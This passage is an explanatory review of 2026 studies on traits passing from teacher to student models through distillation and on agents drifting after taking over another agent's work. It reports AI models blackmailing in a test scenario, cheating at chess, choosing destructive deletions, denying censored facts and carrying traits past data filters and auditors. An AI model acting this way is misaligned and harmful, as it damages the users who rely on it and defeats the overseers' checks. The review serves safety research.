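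Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined what the teacher and student models have to share. They used OLMo models and Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different random starting weights and versions that processed the same pretraining data in a different order. They counted a run as successful if the student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

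| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

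Every row had far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But transfer was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Only that row meets the theorem's condition, since two models with the same random start no longer have the same weights after different pretraining. When the pretraining data differed, the success rate in OLMo was 37% whether or not the models shared a random start.

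*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a larger experiment, which trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

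Such small effects require careful controls. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), data from a Qwen teacher without the trait substantially shifted the preferences of students from other families. This shift would have looked like transfer of the trait if each student had been compared only with itself before training. After correcting for the shift, some preferences still grew with the amount of data, but less reliably than between copies of one model. Traits pass between different base models more readily through ordinary prose, which can carry faint traces of a trait's meaning.

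### What the numbers carry

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation of why the base model matters. Each layer of a language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to them to shift the model's behaviour. They found that telling a teacher to love an animal had much the same effect as adding one steering vector, and that fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. When they removed that vector from the student, more than half of the trait disappeared.

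Adding the steering vector makes a model talk more about cats, but also slightly changes its choice of numbers in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the numbers, from which a copy of the same model can recover the vector. A different model has different internal directions, so the same numbers don't lead it to the same trait. Steering results support this explanation. Models got better at predicting their own trait-influenced numbers when steered with their own vectors, while OLMo got worse at predicting Qwen's when steered with OLMo's vector.

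The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering failed to produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire these preferences from numbers either. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model with different training settings, so a trait's failure to transfer in one setup is weak evidence that it cannot transfer.

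The frequency of each number in a teacher's sequences can carry part of the signal, though what carries the trait seems to depend on the model. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work on chat models in which just shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

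### Capabilities as well as traits

An animal preference is easy to produce with an instruction, so it is a poor stand-in for more complex behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether capabilities could also pass through unrelated text. They fine-tuned a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. They filtered out anything about spelling or counting letters and trained a student on the remaining 11,000 answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% in one setup and 59.8% in another, compared with more than 95% for the teachers. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

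The original model could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have drawn out an existing ability. A second task ruled this out by having the models predict the results of an arbitrary formula, computed by a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in that network's outputs and the student's 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned to predict the outputs only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A student trained on the text alone, as an outsider without access to those probabilities would have to do, learned the answer format but explained none of the variation.

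Both results show the limits of the steering account. The best single vector raised letter counting to only 48.8%. On the formula, it matched the student within the training range but did much worse outside it.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that conditional behaviour and cheating transferred. One teacher switched to French after a female name. A student trained on numbers from that teacher did the same on 23.5% of such prompts, and never after a male name. Another student, whose teacher cheated in a chess environment, attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The researchers looked for setups in which transfer worked, so these experiments show that it is possible, but not how often it would happen by accident.

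### The dispute over LoRA

Researchers usually fine-tune open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the change. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

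Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and full fine-tuning. Transfer was usually strongest at middle ranks. The original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 39.0% for a student of a teacher that favoured cats at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

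The trait also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context. The rank-8 student had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name. When Nief and colleagues tested it with an empty prompt, it mentioned cats in only 2.6% of answers. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings and context.

These experiments cannot establish what happened in closed models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. If it uses LoRA, the GPT-4.1 results could have the same cause as those in Qwen. If it adjusts all the weights, the GPT-4.1 results contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary.

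In a direct reply, Feng and colleagues identified a flaw in how Nief and colleagues had compared ranks: they had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences, the rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

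The failure of full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the examples one by one, while with more examples, a general shift in the model becomes the simpler way to fit them, and that shift carries the trait. A penalty on large weight changes, which also discourages memorising, raised one high-rank student's preference for cats from 0% to about 80%.

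Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its usual strength. They also tried the rate at which the model best predicted unseen sequences, which is closer to what a developer would do. The cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but the owl and dog preferences hardly did.

A related dispute concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for every weight, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust it for each weight. Blank and colleagues argue that adaptive optimizers are needed because, without them, a few very large gradients outweigh the trait's signal.

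| Study | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | No transfer | No transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Transfer in a small Pythia model | Transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Transfer with enough different examples | Transfer with enough different examples |

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model did, so LoRA evidently makes transfer easier but isn't necessary for it. The dependence on the amount of data matters more for developers, who may train on far more than 10,000 outputs from one teacher. They would most easily meet the conditions for transfer when distilling from an earlier version of their own model that shares the student's base model.

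### Agents trained on filtered trajectories

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent could acquire a preference for destructive actions from filtered records of safe work. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "wipe" and "purge". The researchers then trained a student, built from the same Llama model, on the remaining plans.

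The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual activity, in which the agent could choose a destructive action or a milder one. The experiment had two controls. In the first, the student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. In the second, it learned from a format-matched teacher, trained on the same 150 tasks but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, such as one that archives a file instead of deleting it. In another version of the test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its commands took effect in a simulated environment.

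| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Something destroyed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the increase behind the headline result of 35.5% came from learning to write short plans that commit to an action immediately, which the controls, trained on harmless teachers, also learned. When agents could investigate without penalty, both controls chose destructive actions first almost as rarely as the original model, but the deletion teacher's student still did so 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control. That difference is a better estimate than the headline result of how much of the trait transferred.

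The transfer is still imprecise. In the single-plan test, three training runs of the same design gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A more realistic trial on TerminalBench's command-line tasks used a different trait, a habit of giving every user full permissions on a file. The student showed it in two of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish from noise. When a Qwen model learned from the Llama teacher's plans, its average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs fell below the original model. The theorem suggests that transfer should be weaker here, though three runs are too few to confirm it.

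The students kept their general abilities and mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions on deleting things. The change was mainly in what they did by default when the instructions left them a choice, so a test of obedience alone could miss the drift.

### How the filter changes the data

Filtering removed far more from the deletion teacher's data than from the controls'. The deletion teacher often proposed deleting something even when a task did not call for it, so only 64, 245 and 127 of its 400 plans survived in the three runs. The control teachers kept at least 397. The filter also removed all of the deletion teacher's plans for some prompts, leaving only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts with a plan.

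Suppose a teacher writes 100 plans about old files and 100 about reports, and proposes deletion in 80 of the old-file plans and 10 of the report plans. Filtering out those plans leaves 20 about old files and 90 about reports. Every remaining plan is harmless, but old files now make up 18% of the data instead of half. The student has few examples of handling old files safely, and the gaps in its data reflect what the teacher proposed deleting.

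An auditor that reads one plan at a time cannot detect this pattern. Dang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200, and the average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

Runs with fewer surviving plans tended to produce more destructive students, but the trend was not statistically significant. The missing tasks could explain it, but so could the strength of the teacher's trait, because the filter removes more plans from a teacher with a stronger trait and the remaining plans may pass on more of it. The controls can't separate these explanations, since the filter removed almost nothing from their data. Training a control student on the format-matched teacher's plans for only the surviving prompts would isolate the effect of the missing tasks.

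Missing tasks cannot fully explain the transfer. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data, yet destructive choices still rose from 3.8% to 33.1% and from 6.6% to 22.8%, respectively. Copying the visible actions does not explain the transfer either. The deletion teacher's plans that passed the filter used milder tools than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that merely copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait, and they suggest there may be no identifiable carrier if imitation simply moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

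## Experiments on traits that survive data filtering

Dang and colleagues filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool, yet their student model still became more destructive. Developers of commercial models also filter their SFT data to keep out unwanted behaviour. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported in an informal research update that such filtering often works poorly. The team studied three hereditary traits, meaning traits that survive such filtering, in Google's Gemini models.

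The Google DeepMind team concentrated on SFT because of an earlier result. It had applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and these scored similarly to the released models on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating in a programming task and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour therefore seems to come from pretraining and SFT, though the team does not claim this for other model families. Reinforcement learning may still matter indirectly, because if it gives a teacher some trait, SFT on that teacher's responses can pass the trait on.

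### Three traits in Gemini

Date confusion is doubt that the current year is 2026. The researchers gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and counted how often a model expressed this doubt in its reasoning or its answer. To test for negative emotion, they repeatedly told a model that it was wrong and had the emotion in its replies rated from 0 to 10. The blackmail test is a modified version of a scenario from Anthropic, in which an AI agent with access to a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. Another language model scored all three tests.

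Gemini 3 Flash showed all three traits after SFT, but Olmo 3 did not. The team could use this contrast to find out where in training the traits entered.

### Swapping parts of two training pipelines

The team's method, post-training diffing, compares two pipelines, each made up of a base model, a set of prompts and a set of responses. One pipeline has to produce the trait and the other must not. The experimenter then moves parts of one pipeline into the other:

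1. Train the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's responses. If the trait persists, Gemini's own SFT data is not needed to produce it, and pretraining probably plays a part.
2. Keep the base model and the prompts, but have a Gemini model write the responses. If the trait was absent before and now appears, the responses caused it, because nothing else changed.
3. Keep the prompts again, and take some responses from each source. Guess which prompts matter, swap the teacher on those prompts, retrain the model and repeat the tests.

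The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, which already included responses, and collected new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Gemini 3 Flash acquired date confusion and the tendency to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but acquired neither when trained on Olmo's. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses also scored roughly in line with their teachers, so the result is not peculiar to Olmo's data.

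The students did not simply reproduce their teachers' rates, however. They showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

Negative emotion, however, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the Olmo base model scored much lower than the Gemini base model after training on the same data. The team could not tell whether Gemini's SFT prompts give too little guidance on how to react to repeated criticism, or whether some provoke frustrated responses that the student then imitates.

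The student trained on Olmo's responses might have blackmailed less only because, like Olmo 3 itself, it missed the opportunity. If a model never blackmails without noticing the opportunity, then

P(blackmail) = P(notices) × P(blackmail | notices).

Training on Olmo's responses slightly lowered the first factor, but it also produced the lowest value of the second. At least part of the fall therefore came from a change in the trait, not just from the student becoming less capable.

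### Deleting prompts and replacing responses

The team next looked for the prompts responsible. It had a language model pick out the prompts on which Gemini's or Olmo's response had some feature, such as role-play (540 of the 10,000) or the mention of a date (734). For most groups it then trained Gemini 3 Flash on four different mixtures. Role-play prompts had this effect on blackmail, and date prompts had the same effect on date confusion:

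| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo's | Largely absent |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Present |

Replacing Gemini's responses on 5% to 7% of the prompts was enough to remove the trait, but deleting the same prompts barely changed it.

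A simple weighted average can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that the strength of the blackmail trait equals the weighted share of responses that come from Gemini, and that a role-play response counts 100 times as much as any other (an invented figure). If Gemini writes everything, the strength is 1. Deleting the 540 role-play prompts leaves 9,460 responses, all of them from Gemini, so the strength is still 1. If Olmo's responses replace Gemini's on the 540 prompts, it falls to

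9,460 / (9,460 + 540 × 100) ≈ 0.15.

The strength is 0.85 when only the role-play prompts have Gemini's responses. Deletion removes the most relevant examples of how to behave, so the student generalises from what remains, whereas replacement gives it examples of different behaviour.

The average also predicts that if an experimenter picks the teacher for each prompt at random, the trait will grow linearly with Gemini's share of the responses. Date confusion grew almost linearly. Blackmail reached a given level with a smaller share of Gemini responses than predicted, and its scores were noisier.

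The team's explanation for blackmail is that a student picks up Gemini's tendency to play roles and treats the blackmail scenario as a role to play. But almost every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail. One group, less than 1% of the data, consisted of 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts also increased blackmail, so role-play can't be the only cause unless refusals encourage role-play too. By contrast, only the date prompts affected date confusion by more than their share of the data would predict.

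The team calls these results preliminary. It chose most of the groups by guessing, and language models sorted the prompts and scored the students. With several groups and a noisy measure, some of the smaller effects on blackmail could be due to chance. The scenario is also highly contrived, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a released model would blackmail anyone.

### Which explanations remain

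The experiments count strongly against two explanations for date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining cannot have fixed these traits in place, because they disappeared when the same base model was trained on Olmo's responses. The prompts alone cannot have caused them either, because the same prompts produced models both with and without the traits. Both explanations are still possible for negative emotion.

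Subliminal learning is also less likely, because it works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different ones. This argument is weaker than the other two, because some preferences passed between model families in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*.

Two explanations remain. First, some responses may show the trait too faintly for a filter to catch, and the student may generalise from these to stronger forms. Second, training may lead the student to behave like the kind of assistant that would have written all its data. If an assistant that writes like Gemini also tends to doubt the date, the student picks up the doubt even from responses that never mention dates. Both explanations predict that deleting responses will fail and replacing them will work, so the swaps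 cannot distinguish between them. The swaps do count against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the student becomes more or less like Gemini overall, because the three traits would then have risen and fallen together.

Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples from its SFT data and estimated how much each example contributed to behaviours such as validating a user's feelings or presenting both sides of an issue. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples for a given behaviour and retrained the model. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than deleting the same number of examples at random, with refusal the main exception.

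The same methods did much better when the harmful examples were a distinct group. In a mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers and 6,000 harmless conversations, a language model acting as judge found 97% of the risky answers. Removing the 6,000 examples it rated worst cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 18.7% to zero. The judge could therefore recognise bad examples, but most of the ordinary behaviours did not come from a small set of examples.

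Many of those behaviours also seem to have come from the earlier training stage that included reasoning traces, because fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought them out. Changing the SFT teacher, which is how Google DeepMind removed date confusion, might therefore not remove them.

### Replications across model families

Because few outsiders can retrain Gemini, an independent researcher repeated the work with open models and released the code and weights. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts sampled from Olmo 3's SFT distribution, and students from other model families trained on the answers with LoRA. Using different families makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for any trait transfer.

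For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. In the version of the scenario where the agent's goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's plans, the results were:

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
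| Gemma's responses, 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's responses, but Qwen's on the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

Replacing 4.2% of the responses therefore removed about four-fifths of the increase, while deleting the same responses removed none of it. The replacements came from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 2% of its own runs. The 25.8% combines three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so the increase is well outside the variation between runs. The rate for the original model is based on 7 cases in 150, so it is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

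Blackmail did not pass to two smaller students. After training on Gemma's responses, Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in at most 1% of runs and Llama 3.2 3B in one run of 30. The Llama result is weak evidence about the trait, because nearly half of that student's responses broke down into gibberish. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario but dismissed the affair as a private matter. Size may not explain the difference from Nemotron, which had already learned to act as a chat assistant, while the Qwen and Llama students started from base models.

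Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B, an unusually negative model, to its student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A filter deleted every response that a judge rated 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion, about 1,000 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 for negative emotion when the researcher repeatedly told it that it was wrong. Deleting every response flagged in any of several judging passes nearly doubled the deletions but lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the additional deletions were borderline, rated 1 or 2.

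These scores are low on a scale of 10, and the student's outbursts were milder than its teacher's. A student of Llama 3.1 70B scored even lower, which suggests that the emotion came from Gemma rather than from distillation in general. The choice of teacher mattered here but made little difference in Google DeepMind's experiments. Those experiments used a different student and different teachers, and no one has tested which difference explains the discrepancy.

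The researcher also tested whether the student was negative because it identified as Gemma. Deleting every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as negative.

### Censorship with almost nothing to filter

In the last of these replications, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on topics that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and the treatment of the Uyghurs. A Llama 3.2 3B student trained on the teacher's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after the researcher deleted the only four responses that a classifier found on subjects sensitive in China. The student still denied about 35% of the facts. The Llama base model denied about 1%, but it is a weak reference because base models often fail to answer questions at all.

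Adding honest answers about China reduced the student's denials, which deleting data had not done. The researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. When Qwen answered the new prompts, the student denied 48% of the facts. When Gemma 3 27B, which was honest on these topics, answered them, the student denied about 5%. Early follow-up work suggests that the 35% figure may still have an ordinary explanation, such as general political content in the data.

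A company called CTGT got the opposite result. It distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model for financial work and found no sign that the censorship had carried over, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and AI models from four developers judged the answers. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said the evidence showed that the state had held people in them.

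The two results are compatible. CTGT focused its distillation on calculations such as option prices and discounted cash flow, which reveal little about how the teacher treats politics, whereas the Olmo prompts cover a wide range of conversation. The students also came from different base models. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer, so its result does not show that distillation from a censored teacher is safe in general.

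### Traits carried by correct answers

A trait can also pass through answers selected only for being correct. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. Their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered thousands of questions, mostly in science and engineering. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly, so the three students of each base model, one for each version, trained on correct answers to the same questions.

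They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an agent has to choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the share of these scenarios in which the model avoided the harm:

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
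| Granite 4.1 8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite is an IBM model, so the trait passed to another model family. The transfer was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral Small, and the Granite student then showed almost no effect. Refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The students mainly picked up the particular trade-off that Tang and Yen had trained into the teachers, and did not become generally more or less safe.

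To find what carried the trait, Tang and Yen gave both modified teachers the same text up to each point in an answer and compared their preferred next tokens. The teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reliably reduce the gaps. Much of the signal was in a few word choices that a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag, but a good part of it was elsewhere.

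Paraphrasing did not remove the trait either. Three models reworded the teachers' answers, and in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. A paraphrase keeps the original teacher's reasoning and many of its word choices, whereas Google DeepMind's replacements were new answers from another model. The paraphraser can also add its own drift. Training on the unmodified teacher's answers lowered the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had reworded them and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had.

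Replacing whole answers worked better. When the unmodified teacher's answers replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's, the Qwen2.5 student was statistically indistinguishable from one trained only on the unmodified teacher's answers. For the Granite student, three-quarters had to be replaced. These shares are far larger than the 5% or so that sufficed for role-play and blackmail, probably because no small group of science questions bears directly on the trade-off between goals and harm.

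On-policy distillation also passed on the trait, even though the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it. The Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's scores, and in 35.8% when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's. A developer using this method has no teacher-written responses to filter and would have to examine the teacher itself.

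After distillation, ordinary SFT on 5,000 safe responses lowered harm avoidance below 8% in every student and made the students more willing to comply with harmful requests. DPO on pairs of safer and less safe responses raised harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still scored lower than the unmodified teacher's, at 39.3% versus 52.1% for Qwen2.5 and 65.5% versus 72.5% for Granite. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test scenarios, but Tang and Yen's significance tests compare students scenario by scenario, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the same student were trained again.

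## Experiments in which agents observe other agents

All the traits and capabilities in the last four sections passed into a student model's weights. Context conditioning leaves the weights fixed, so a researcher can easily test for it by running the same model with and without another agent's text in its context.

A difference between the two runs can have several causes. The agent may imitate, repeating an action just because it is in its context. It may treat the other agent's behaviour as information, like a driver who turns round because the cars ahead are turning round. Or it may lose track of its own goal, for example by inferring a goal from the other agent's actions. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions should help an agent that has lost track of its goal, but they may do little for one that has kept its goal and imitates anyway. An agent that is using information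 well needs no remedy. Most experiments measure only the change in behaviour, so evidence about its cause has to come from the details of their designs.

### Taking over another agent's work

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied models that continue a task after another model has strayed from its goal. They used a simulated stock-trading task designed by Rauno Arike and colleagues. A model manages money for a fictional hedge fund, with instructions in its system prompt to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Each quarter it receives a budget, a list of stocks and accurate forecasts. Favouring low-emission stocks is incompatible with maximising profit in the simulation, but the model also receives messages that push it towards those stocks, such as a report of contaminated groundwater, and praise if it gives in.

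The goal-drift score at step t is

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that fit the opposite goal, and B is the total budget. If an agent with $10 million holds $7 million in profitable stocks and $3 million in low-emission ones, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks, so 0 means full adherence to the goal and 1 means complete drift. The score describes the current portfolio and doesn't add up past mistakes, so an agent that corrects its holdings returns to zero.

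GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, drifted under the pressure when it worked alone for 30 steps. The newer models' drift stayed at or near zero. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, presented as the history of the task so far, and let the model continue for ten steps. They also ran two related tests. In the reversal test, a model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions instead. In the conflict test, there was no history or pressure, but a user message asked for the opposite of what the system prompt required.

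| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | Reversal test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Switched goals | Always obeyed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched goals | Always obeyed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Followed the drift | Kept the old goal | Third best |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Followed the drift | Switched goals | Mostly obeyed the user |
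| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Knew the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched goals | Mostly obeyed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Kept the old goal | Mostly obeyed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Knew the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched goals | Better than without reasoning |

If models drifted because they give too little weight to the system prompt, the conflict test should predict which ones drift. It does for the two GPT-5 models but not for the others. Qwen3-235B was among the models that drifted most easily when given a history, even though it usually followed the system prompt in a direct conflict. Gemini mostly followed the user in a direct conflict but switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed. The comparison covers only seven configurations, with ten runs each in the conflict test, so it could miss a moderate correlation.

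All the takeover runs also continued the same GPT-4o-mini record, so the ten runs per model show how much a model's response to that record varies, but not how it would respond to a different one.

### Inherited text and inherited holdings

A model that takes over the task inherits the first agent's portfolio as well as its text. Suppose all quarterly budgets are equal and the first agent has spent 30 of them on low-emission stocks. If its successor spends the next ten on profitable stocks but never sells the old ones, the successor's final score is 30/40 = 0.75, even though it bought the right stocks every time.

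Menon and colleagues saw this pattern in a two-phase version of the task. The system prompt told the agent to reduce the fund's emissions below a threshold, then immediately switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old stocks. In a related run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B identified two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

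The researchers count this as drift because the system prompt says the whole budget, including earlier investments, must serve the goal. But a model that buys the right stocks has not adopted the wrong goal, and the score doesn't separate the two failures.

This also complicates a finding about context length. Drift after a takeover was higher when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16, and Menon and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may increase drift. But the same behaviour can score higher after a longer first phase because there is more to sell. If GPT-4o-mini bought only low-emission stocks, a successor that buys correctly and never sells would end at 26/36 = 0.72 in the shorter version and 42/52 = 0.81 in the longer one.

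Ambiguous instructions also explain some of the drift. When the researchers removed the system prompt's requirement to use existing investments, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully after a takeover. The change made little difference to most other models.

In a second task, the agent ordered a queue of emergency-room patients. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, that the length of the simulations may matter, or that models hold different values about the two choices. Up to four patients also leave the queue at each step, so the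 first agent's decisions don't last as long as a portfolio does.

### Text passed along a chain of models

A takeover involves only one handover, but small changes could add up over many. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this with transmission chains, a method from research on human culture. A model received a human-written text and an instruction, and its output went to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of 20 starting texts, three instructions and six models.

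One starting text was an angry message that ended a friendship and called the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but politely. In the chain with the instruction to take inspiration, it had become an essay on authentic relationships, and in the chain with the instruction to continue, a eulogy for a dear friend.

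Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, which are stable values that texts approach from different starting points. They fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

x₅₀ = I + s · x₀.

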